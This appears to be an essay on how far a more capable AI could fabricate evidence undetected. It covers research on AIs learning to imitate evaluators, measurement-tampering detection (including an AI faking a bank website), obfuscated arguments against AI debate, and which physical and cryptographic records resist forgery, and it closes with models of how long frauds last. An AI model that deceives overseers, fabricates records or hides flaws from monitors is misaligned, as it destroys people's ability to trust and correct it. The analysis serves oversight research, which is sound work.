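In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, without making any mistakes, and an AI learns to predict the labels. Later the AI is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. The training data fits equally well with an AI that has learned to judge the code, which would call it incorrect, and one that has learned to predict the engineer, which would call it correct.

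Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn their pattern, every AI that earns the highest possible reward will copy those mistakes. They also prove that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a method that treats all equally capable AIs alike may still produce one that imitates the evaluator.

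It follows that no method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI. But the second theorem shows only that such a method may fail, so one that worked 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with it. The proofs also assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues do not rule out methods that examine the inside of an AI, and suggest using them to give better feedback.

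*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes similar, earlier experiments on four datasets in which several measurements could all be wrong together. In one dataset, short computer programs simulate the robbery of a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault for something that shines like a diamond, something as hard as one and the word "Diamond". A program might remove the diamond, leave a hard rock behind and rewrite the functions that report the other two results.

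The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to tell real diamonds from faked ones. One method relied on tampering that falsified only some of the measurements. If the hardness test indicates a diamond and the other two tests don't, something has probably interfered. A classifier trained to recognise such cases may also recognise tampering that falsified all three measurements.

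This method did best on a collection of stories in which an AI must meet a profit target and sometimes fakes the bank's website, but was still far from perfect. It also beat the simple methods on a collection about edited text. No method helped much with judging whether code was correct. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple ones, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how well they did. They fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers according to its discussion, but came close according to its summary.

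All the models were small by current standards, and the researchers wrote the tampering by hand. Of the 20,000 diamond programs where tampering was possible, about 3,000 had measurements that disagreed and 2,000 had successful fakes. A more skilful tamperer would leave fewer failed attempts to learn from, so the method might work less well against the tamperers people most need to catch.

### A flaw that nobody can find

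Another approach is to have a second AI look for the lie. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs debate before a human judge, each trying to point out the other's errors. In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that the opponent knows it contains a flaw but can't say where. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

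For example, a quick test can show that a thousand-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor in either the lower or the upper half of the possible range. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but may have no practical way to find out which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range this way and the honest debater has to guess each time, the honest debater has about one chance in a thousand of following the flaw through ten splits.

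Here the judge could run the quick test and ignore the argument, but most disputes have no such test. She can't reject every argument that the opponent says has an undiscovered flaw, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a sound argument.

A large set of false records might escape detection for the same reason. The records could contradict each other in a way that would take too long to find, even for a capable AI. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without much more computation than the dishonest one uses. Their proof applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on very small changes in the probability of each step.

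### How far can inference replace observation?

Every held-out check relies on the fabricator not being able to infer the hidden fact. Information theory puts a limit on inference. Let X be the hidden fact, Y everything the fabricator has observed and Z whatever it works out from Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the measure that Yudkowsky used for evidence. Better reasoning can extract more of the information in Y, but it can't add any. If nothing the fabricator has seen depends on whether a pipe burst in the Leeds hotel, it can only say how often hotel pipes burst.

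In practice, Y may contain more information than anyone realises, such as a plumber's invoice or a run of bad reviews. Suppose a story has to match ten independent facts that the fabricator hasn't seen. If the fabricator can narrow each down to two equally likely possibilities, it will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, but if it can infer each with 99 per cent confidence, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Held-out checks are therefore much stronger when they concern accidents than when they concern routine events.

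Chaotic systems, in which small differences grow rapidly, produce many such accidents. If an initial error δ doubles every T days, the time before it reaches a size Δ is

t = T log₂(Δ / δ)

Suppose uncertainty about a drifting buoy's position starts at one metre and doubles every day, reaching about a kilometre after ten days. Predicting the position equally well twenty days ahead would require knowing the starting position to within a millimetre, and thirty days ahead would require a thousandth of a millimetre. A cleverer forecaster could use a better model of the currents but would still need to measure where the buoy is. The atmosphere is even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at smaller scales grow faster, so ever finer measurements would extend a forecast by less and less. Forecasters usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two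 weeks.

An AI that wanted to fake tomorrow's footage from a harbour camera might therefore be able to predict the tide, but not the shape of every cloud. Chaos limits what it can predict, not what it can observe, so if it had access to another camera on the same harbour, it could wait until tomorrow and copy the sky.

### A date hidden in the seeds

A fabricator also has to guess what later investigators will be able to infer from the evidence it leaves. Tests invented after a forger's death have exposed forgeries, and new tests can also expose false statements about how someone produced a number.

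In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published several elliptic curves, which are equations used in encryption. The method for choosing each curve started from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes that looked random. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had picked them to produce curves it could break. Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas of the NSA in 2014 to ask about the seeds. Solinas replied that he had made them by scrambling a humorous English sentence he could no longer remember, though he thought it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

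Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for finding the sentence. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic showed that there was no sentence. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes rebuilding the procedure and getting the same seeds. The seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

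This was possible because two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so a computer can try them all. As Cook notes, the search still took a lot of brute force, and someone had to think of what to try. A false match is practically impossible, since there are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

The result also makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of choice. The known technique for hiding a weakness would have exploited 70 bits. It remains unexplained why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

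Solinas seems to have been honestly mistaken, but a liar who told the same story would have had no obvious reason to expect the seeds to expose the lie. They had been public for 26 years, and nobody had noticed that they recorded the second when the program started. An AI fabricator might foresee that risk. If the programmer had started the generator from physical noise instead of the clock, the seeds would not have revealed a date.

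## Which physical and cryptographic records resist a more intelligent forger?

Most forgers exposed by their materials had chosen the wrong ones. Scientists at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research, found that a watercolour supposedly painted in the 1920s by the Russian artist Nataliya Goncharova contained a blue dye that did not go on sale until 1935. A better-informed forger would have used another blue, just as Kujau could have avoided whitener and polyester thread.

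Radioactive materials are harder to forge because they decay at a rate that no forger, however intelligent, can change. Digital files don't age, so people protect them with mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve, but a more intelligent forger might solve them.

### Carbon from nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s sharply raised the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air. The level began to fall after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Plants take in carbon from the air, so the linseed oil in paint preserves the level from the year the flax grew. According to Eos' *Radiocarbon's Blast from the Past*, this "bomb pulse" let laboratories date recent material to within one or two years.

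The bomb pulse exposed a painting that the American forger Robert Trotter had dated 1866. Researchers took a speck of paint less than a millimetre across and found far more carbon-14 in its binder than anything alive in 1866 could have contained. Artnet News' *The Nuclear Bomb Tests of the 1940s Can Help Identify Forged Paintings* reports that the level matched either the late 1950s or the mid-1980s. Both dates fit because carbon-14 in the air passed through the same level as it rose and again as it fell. Lopatka's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* explains that Trotter had put modern paint on an old canvas, and warns that varnish and restoration can blur the result.

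A better recipe would not have helped Trotter, because all the fresh oil on sale in the 1980s came from plants that grew after the nuclear tests. He would have needed access to oil from before them.

Radiocarbon dating is becoming a weaker check on forgers because of fossil fuels, which are so old that their carbon-14 has decayed. Burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. In 2021 the level fell below where it stood before the nuclear weapons tests, and new plants had the same carbon-14 level as plants from 1955. Eos reports that by about 2050, a new T-shirt will match a Viking tunic from 1050. Fiona Brock, a radiocarbon specialist at Cranfield University, warned that good forgers could exploit this, or at least create doubt about what is genuine. Laboratories can add other tests, such as one for caesium-137, which the bombs also released.

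### Lead in the false Vermeers

The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren forged works by the 17th-century master Johannes Vermeer, and one of them ended up with the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war, van Meegeren faced a possible treason charge for selling a Vermeer to the enemy, so he confessed that he had painted it himself. Many people thought he was lying to escape the charge.

*The Mysterious Box* (Keisch, 1970) recounts that van Meegeren painted on genuinely old canvases, chose pigments Vermeer might have used and hardened the paint artificially. Court-appointed experts found the hardening agent, a modern plastic, and traces of a modern blue. A few people still believed that at least one of the pictures was a real Vermeer. Toh notes that those who remained unconvinced were earlier buyers and art historians with reputations to protect.

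A test of the white paint answered them. Painters have used white lead for about two thousand years, and it contains a little lead-210, a radioactive form of lead with a half-life of 22 years. In the ore, uranium decays through radium into new lead-210 as fast as the old lead-210 disappears. Smelting removes most of the radium and leaves the lead-210, which then dwindles until it matches the small amount of radium that remains. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) expressed this as

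P − R = (P₀ − R) e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / 22 per year

P and R are the present radioactivity of the lead-210 and the radium, P₀ is the lead-210's radioactivity just after smelting, and t is the number of years since then. In ten pictures from the 18th century or earlier, P and R were equal within the error of measurement. In modern white lead, P was usually many times larger than R.

Suppose a painting dated 1616 is tested in 1966, and P is 2.0 and R is 0.1 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. The difference of 1.9 would have halved almost sixteen times in 350 years, so P₀ would have been more than 100,000. The highest starting value that Keisch and colleagues calculated for any real sample was about 200, so the lead can't be that old. They could not work out exact ages because starting values varied widely, but the test easily distinguishes 300 years from 30. According to Keisch,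 every suspected van Meegeren tested, including the best, had paint no more than 30 or 40 years old.

Van Meegeren could harden new paint in an oven, but he could not age new lead by three centuries. The test dates when the lead was smelted, not when the picture was painted, so if he had known about it, he could have looked for old lead as he had for old canvas. He had little reason to expect such a test, although a physicist had tried the principle in 1928 on one old and one recent sample of lead. A fabricator that had read everything in print would probably have noticed that result, but it would still have had to find old lead.

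### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 North Korea made a false declaration about Yongbyon, where it controlled the buildings, the staff and all the records. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods there. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea declared that it had done this work in a single campaign in 1990.

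Freshly separated plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount present later shows how much time has passed:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1, with λ = ln 2 / 14.3 = 0.0485 per year

| Years since separation | Ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
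| 2 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 15.7% |

The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is negligible over a few years because its half-life is more than four centuries.

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium. If North Korea had separated all of it in spring 1990, every wipe taken in mid-1992 should have given a ratio of roughly 10 or 11 per cent. But according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the analyses suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which by the formula would have left residue with ratios of about 16, 10 and 5 per cent.

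The IAEA also compared the finished plutonium with traces left in the waste and the glove boxes. The proportions of plutonium-240 differed, although material from the same fuel should have matched. This implied that North Korea had processed more fuel rods than it had declared.

North Korea could have written perfectly consistent operating logs for a single campaign, but no log would have changed the residue. It also could not write the test results, because the IAEA sent the samples to its own laboratory in Austria and to others in Europe and the United States. North Korean officials replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

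A better-informed government could have declared all three campaigns and lied only about the amount of plutonium. It would have admitted much of what the inspectors discovered, but it might have protected the more important secret. The inspectors could tell from the wipes when people had worked with plutonium, but not how much there was. The IAEA could say only that undeclared "grams or kilograms" might exist. A few extra grams would have had little military use, whereas several kilograms might have been enough for a bomb.

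North Korea did better at keeping inspectors away from evidence than at explaining it. Satellite photographs showed that someone had covered an outdoor waste site with earth and landscaped it, and that earth now hid the lower floor of a two-storey building. Inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw only the upper storey and had no equipment for finding a basement. When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying the sites were military.

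In 1994 North Korea emptied the reactor so fast that inspectors could no longer select rods from known positions in the core. It offered to let them sample the rods later, from the storage pond. The IAEA refused because, without each rod's original position, "future measurements would be meaningless". The rods still contained isotopes that recorded their history, but North Korea had destroyed the position information that inspectors needed to interpret those isotopes.

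A fabricator with good laboratories could prepare material that fitted its story. It would have to make the plutonium, the waste and the stray residue match, even in places it didn't expect inspectors to swab. Human helpers might be more useful, since one person could switch a sample on its way to the laboratory or change the result afterwards. An AI that controlled the laboratory's instruments could report any ratio it liked. Inspectors can rely on the rate of decay only if they can choose their own samples and have them measured by someone the fabricator doesn't control.

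### Fingerprints for files

A digital file has no physical residue that a forger would have to remove, and a copy made today can be identical to the original. But people can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file while they still trust it.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string called its hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash. If a hospital publishes the hash of a patient's record today, anyone who sees the record in ten years can recalculate the hash to check whether the record has changed. The hash reveals practically nothing about the patient.

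In 1991 Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta, who worked for the American research company Bellcore, described how to date documents in this way. A simple service could record each hash and the time it arrived, but a dishonest employee could then backdate a document for a friend. In their scheme, each new certificate therefore depends on the one before:

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, hₙ, tₙ)

H is the hash function, hₙ is the hash of the nth document, tₙ is the time, and Lₙ is a link included in the next certificate. To insert a false document after number 500, the employee would have to change link 501 and every later link, including those in certificates customers already had.

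Surety, a company that grew out of this work, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times* in 1995. Each hash summarised all the documents customers had submitted that week. To backdate a document to one of those weeks, a forger would have to alter the printed hash in every copy that somebody might check. John Drewe planted false catalogues in two London libraries, but this forger would need to visit libraries all over the world. The protection would be much weaker if everyone looked up old issues in a single online archive, because whoever controlled the archive could change the hash they saw.

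A forger could leave the newspapers unaltered and look for a second file with the printed hash. With SHA-256, guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A forger who prepares both files in advance would need only about 2¹²⁸, because any two files that share a hash will do. He could submit the harmless one for stamping and produce the other years later. At a billion trillion guesses per second, finding such a pair would take about 11 billion years.

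Those figures assume that nobody has a better method than guessing, but there is one for SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, using about 2⁶³ calculations instead of the 2⁸⁰ that guessing would have required. However, nobody has published a practical way to create a file that matches a SHA-1 hash someone else has already chosen.

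### A dated lie is still a lie

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, not that the record is true. Suppose the brake company invents its committee meeting in June, after an accident. If the regulator accepts only minutes timestamped in March, the company is too late. But if the company planned the deception in March, it could have obtained a genuine timestamp for the false minutes then.

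A company could also have several versions stamped and later reveal the one that suits it. Someone who stamps all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions about next year will have one set that is entirely correct. That set will look like foresight unless people can find out about the other 1,023.

To show that a record is no older than it appears, someone has to include a fact that nobody could have known earlier, which is why kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. If a photograph contains a number that a public source generated at noon, and its hash was timestamped at one o'clock, a forger had only an hour to make it. That limit would have severely restricted someone retouching photographs in a darkroom, but it barely restricts an image generator that needs a few seconds.

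Timestamps are more useful when people stamp records routinely, before anyone has a reason to lie about them. If the US National Archives had timestamped a scan of Lincoln's pardon in 1997, anyone who compared the scan with the document would have seen that the date had been altered.

### Signatures and signed photographs

People use a *digital signature* to show who made a file, which a timestamp cannot do. The signature relies on two related numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. However, a thief who copies the key can produce equally valid signatures, and so can an employee who is persuaded to sign something false.

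Camera makers including Leica, Nikon and Sony have begun to build signing into their products, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard attaches a signed record of a file's origin and editing history, often called content credentials. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) emphasise that a valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the record has not changed since, but not that the record is true.

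Nemecek and colleagues found that a validly signed file can carry contradictory claims about where it came from. They propose checking the signed record together with any invisible watermark in the picture, a method that correctly classified all 3,500 of their test images. However, those images came from their own experiments with one especially durable type of watermark, and the method cannot detect a contradiction in an image that has no watermark. They cite a survey in which only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

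A working camera with a secure key can still sign a misleading photograph. If somebody places a convincing picture in front of the lens, the camera will sign an accurate image of that picture. The signature still helps, because a forger must stage something physical or attack the camera instead of just generating a file.

### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

Signatures could also be forged without stealing the private key. The private and public keys are mathematically related, so anyone who could calculate the private key from the public key could sign whatever they liked. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do this for the signatures most people use today. Standards bodies have therefore been introducing "post-quantum" replacements, many of which rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

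AI systems have begun to find flaws in the proposed replacements. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The attack halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, according to CyberScoop. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) recounts that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme before any production system depended on it.

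On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, and the most prominent result was a new quantum attack. It applies to lattices with a special repeating structure, which the NIST standards use for efficiency. The attack is notable because the computation it requires rises slowly as the lattice grows. In simplified form, doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the computation by 2²⁵⁶ if it grew as 2ⁿ, but by only 2¹⁷ if it grew as n^(log₂ n), as in the new type of attack.

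The attack is infeasible at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts who saw the results two weeks early, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of two NIST standards. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far out of reach. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Anthropic's other results made the panel more confident in lattices without the special structure.

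*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists three standards whose security analysis the attack might affect. Two of them, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, are for signatures, and some organisations already sign software with ML-DSA. Ryan advises users to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and was still confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster.

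Some other discoveries are harder to judge because they are secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government has not revealed which systems are affected. The National Security Agency recommended an immediate move to post-quantum methods (quoted in Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised by this advice because those methods are all relatively new. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

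### Why a timestamp can outlast a signature

Suppose someone learns in 2030 to calculate the private keys of a popular signature scheme. They could write a letter, date it 2026 and sign it with a dead minister's key, and the signature would pass every check. Genuine letters with the same kind of signature would also lose most of their value as evidence, because nobody could tell them from new forgeries.

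A timestamp based on hashes would still authenticate the genuine letters. If the hash of a signed letter appeared in a newspaper in 2026, someone must have signed the letter by then, four years before anybody could forge the signature. A chain of hashes has no private key to calculate, so breaking the signature scheme would not break the timestamp. Many commercial services instead sign the date with their own private key, and a forger who could calculate that key could backdate any document.

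The attack Anthropic published on 30 November concerns lattices, which SHA-256 does not use. Quantum computers also threaten hashes much less than they threaten today's signatures. The best general quantum method would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find an input that matches a given SHA-256 hash. NIST has standardised a signature scheme, SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions. But while the US government keeps the affected systems secret, outsiders can't be sure that the undisclosed discoveries don't involve hashes.

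### Access to objects and unproved mathematics

No one has proved that SHA-256 or any of these signature schemes is secure. Published security proofs typically show that breaking a scheme would be as hard as solving some other problem, which cryptographers assume is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) gives the example of a well-known 2012 paper that offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for a kind of lattice cryptography, on the assumption that certain problems about structured lattices were hard. The blog argues that no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption.

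Other widely held assumptions can fail too. OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis about 3-SAT has already led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. CIRG mentions this as separate from Anthropic's work.

| Record | The protection holds as long as | What kind of limit it is |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 in paint | The forger can't get organic material with the right carbon-14 level | Access, and weaker since 2021 |
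| Lead-210 in white lead | The forger can't get old lead | Access |
| Americium in a glove box | Inspectors choose the samples and an independent laboratory tests them | Access |
| Hash in a printed newspaper | Honest copies survive, and nobody can find a second file with the same hash | Access for the copies, unproved mathematics for the hash |
| Digital signature | The private key stays secret, and nobody can calculate it | Access for the key, unproved mathematics for the calculation |
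| Signed photograph | The signature is secure and the scene in front of the lens is real | The same as for a signature, plus access to the scene |

If the mathematical assumption behind a signature scheme is false, only a lack of skill prevented forgery, and a sufficiently intelligent fabricator could overcome that. The damage would also be much wider than from a physical forgery. A forger who finds a supply of old lead can paint a few more fake Vermeers, but one who can calculate private keys can forge any signature made with that scheme, including those dated years earlier.

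Archivists can prepare for the failure of a hash function by timestamping their old records again with a newer one. This works only if they do it before a forger can exploit the old function, so they depend on warnings like the ones Anthropic published about HAWK and lattices. A forger that discovered a weakness first would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

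## How long can a false picture last before reality contradicts it?

The lead in van Meegeren's fake Vermeers was wrong for a seventeenth-century painting from the day he painted them, but nobody measured it until the 1960s. A record that the forger can't alter exposes a forgery only when somebody checks it, finds a contradiction and acts on it. If people rarely take these steps, even a poor fabrication can last for years.

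### The exposure rate

Suppose a trading company borrows money against copper that it does not have. The bank sends someone to the warehouse four times a year. Each visit has a 90 per cent chance of turning up something that contradicts the company's claim, such as an empty bay. There is then a 30 per cent chance that someone at the bank realises what this means and acts. Multiplying these numbers gives the *exposure rate*, the expected number of times per year that people check a fabrication, find a contradiction and recognise it as false:

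4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.08 per year

If the bank has several channels, their rates add up:

h = Σ nᵢ cᵢ rᵢ

For each channel *i*, nᵢ is the number of checks per year, cᵢ is the chance that a check shows a contradiction, and rᵢ is the chance that someone recognises it and acts. If exposure is equally likely at any moment, the chance that the fabrication survives for *t* years is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

and its expected life is 1/h. The copper lie would last about 11 months on average. It would have a 34 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. Yet it would survive the first two weeks about 96 per cent of the time, so a company that only needs a loan approved by the end of the month has little to fear from the bank's visits.

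The bank would expose the lie much sooner by acting on more contradictions than by improving its inspections. If its staff acted on 90 per cent of contradictions instead of 30, the lie's expected life would fall from 11 months to less than four. If inspectors never missed an empty bay, it would fall only to 10 months. *Stern* likewise failed to act when a police chemist warned it about its Hitler papers.

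A more skilful fabricator mainly reduces the chance that a check shows a contradiction. If the company could fool the warehouse inspectors 99 per cent of the time, the expected life of its lie would rise to 83 years. But suppose that about once every two years a customer demands delivery of the copper, which the company can't provide, and that the customer's complaint has a 90 per cent chance of exposing the lie. This adds 0.45 a year to the exposure rate and cuts the expected life to about 26 months. Even if the company fooled the inspectors every time, customers' demands would still limit the lie's expected life.

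### Where the model breaks

The formula assumes each check is an independent chance of exposure, but the same person may make the same mistake each time. Suppose 30 per cent of bank officers would act on an empty bay and the other 70 per cent would always accept the company's excuse. If the same officer handles every check, the company has a 70 per cent chance of never being exposed, while the formula would put that chance close to zero.

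The timing of checks matters too. If the bank always visits on the first day of each quarter, a company that starts lying on the second day has three months before the next visit. The formula would give a 24 per cent chance of exposure in that time, even though nobody checks.

The exposure rate can also change, rising if a fraud keeps growing or people start comparing their doubts, and falling if witnesses die or the fabricator learns what inspectors look for. Adding the channels together assumes that they fail independently, which is wrong if one party controls several of them. I would use the model to see which factor matters most in a particular case, not to predict when a fraud will be exposed.

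### Four deceptions that lasted for years

| Deception | Start | Exposure | Deciding contact with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's grain reports | 1958 | Leaders changed course in 1960–61 | People had too little to eat |
| Madoff's investment fund | Early 1990s by his own account, earlier according to investigators | December 2008 | Clients asked for more money than he had |
| Volkswagen's emissions software | 2009 models | September 2015 | Researchers measured exhaust on the road |
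| Wirecard's missing cash | 2015 at the latest, according to prosecutors | June 2020 | Banks said they did not hold the money |

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. The regulators' violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, says the signals the software used "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

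Regulators routinely tested cars, but neither of the two testing programmes described in a briefing hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) indicated a problem. More tests of the same sort would have been useless, because the software left them almost no chance of contradicting the company's claims. Measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road would have exposed the company immediately, but the official tests did not do that.

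Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the emissions of a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW in the laboratory with those on the road. In normal driving, Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The university published its results in March 2014 (DieselNet). Volkswagen admitted what it had done 18 months later, after the EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The company was also charged with obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*. Destroying its own files couldn't stop other people from measuring the exhaust of cars it had sold.

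Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, sent clients statements showing trades he had never made. The analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in 2000. Its staff examined Madoff's business several times but never confirmed his trades with an independent body. The clearing house that kept records of share ownership could have told them that Madoff did not hold the shares. During the financial crisis of 2008, clients tried to withdraw about $7 billion, which he did not have.

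Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in bank accounts, which it eventually said were in the Philippines. The *Financial Times* had questioned its accounting since 2015, but in 2019 the German financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. When the auditors tried to confirm the money in June 2020, the two Philippine banks said Wirecard's documents were false and the company was not a client. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

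In China, reality contradicted the false reports much sooner. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, though the later official figure was about 200 million. The state based its share of the grain on the inflated reports, and people were going hungry by the following spring. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, and Mao Zedong dismissed him. By most estimates, the famine killed tens of millions of people.

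Millions of people knew about the food shortage without having to inspect a granary, but officials who reported it risked punishment, and the leaders who could have changed the policy were not starving themselves. In the model, this was a failure of recognition and action, and more frequent checks would have done little to fix it.

These four deceptions are famous partly because of how long they lasted and how much damage they caused, so they are a poor guide to how long deceptions typically last.

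### How long do ordinary frauds last?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects much more ordinary cases, in which people use their jobs to steal from or defraud their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The table compares the durations of these frauds with those the simple model would give for the same median.

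| Time to detection | ACFE cases | Constant exposure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | 29% |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 21% |
| 13–24 months | 22% | 25% |
| 25–60 months | 17% | 22% |
| More than 60 months | 5% | 3% |

The match is better than I expected from such a crude model. The real cases include slightly more very short frauds, and more very long ones, than the model predicts. We should see this if some frauds are easier to catch than others, because the easy ones are caught early and the hard ones remain. A fraud that has already lasted five years is therefore likely to last longer from that point than a new one.

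The ACFE can only count frauds that somebody caught, and its members chose which cases to submit. Undetected frauds could have lasted much longer, and there may be many of them, since Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light.

Access to the records seems to help a fraud last. Frauds typically lasted 8 months when committed by ordinary employees, 14 when committed by managers and 23 when committed by owners and executives. Frauds involving false financial statements lasted 24 months, compared with 9 for thefts of cash on hand. An AI that ran a company's accounts would have at least as much access to them as an executive.

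How long a fraud lasted also varied with how it was found. Frauds typically lasted 6 months when surveillance or monitoring caught them and 7 months when automated transaction checks did, but 18 months when external audits caught them and 24 when the police alerted the organisation. This doesn't prove that monitoring would have caught the longer frauds sooner, since it may simply catch frauds that are easier to detect.

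### Do large conspiracies leak?

Tips led to 43 per cent of the ACFE's detections, far more than any other method. A conspiracy that needs many people might therefore be hard to keep secret, and the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how hard. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each of *N* conspirators has a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. For a conspiracy of constant size, the chance of exposure by time *t* is

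L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

He estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had reached a 50 per cent chance of exposure by then.

| Secret | People involved | Years | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet surveillance revealed by Edward Snowden | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
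| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Grimes used the lowest estimate, about four in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If NASA had faked the Moon landings and all 411,000 of its workers had known, the secret would have had a 95 per cent chance of coming out within 3.7 years. To keep the risk of exposure below 5 per cent, a conspiracy could include about 2,500 people if it had to last five years, but only 125 if it had to last a century.

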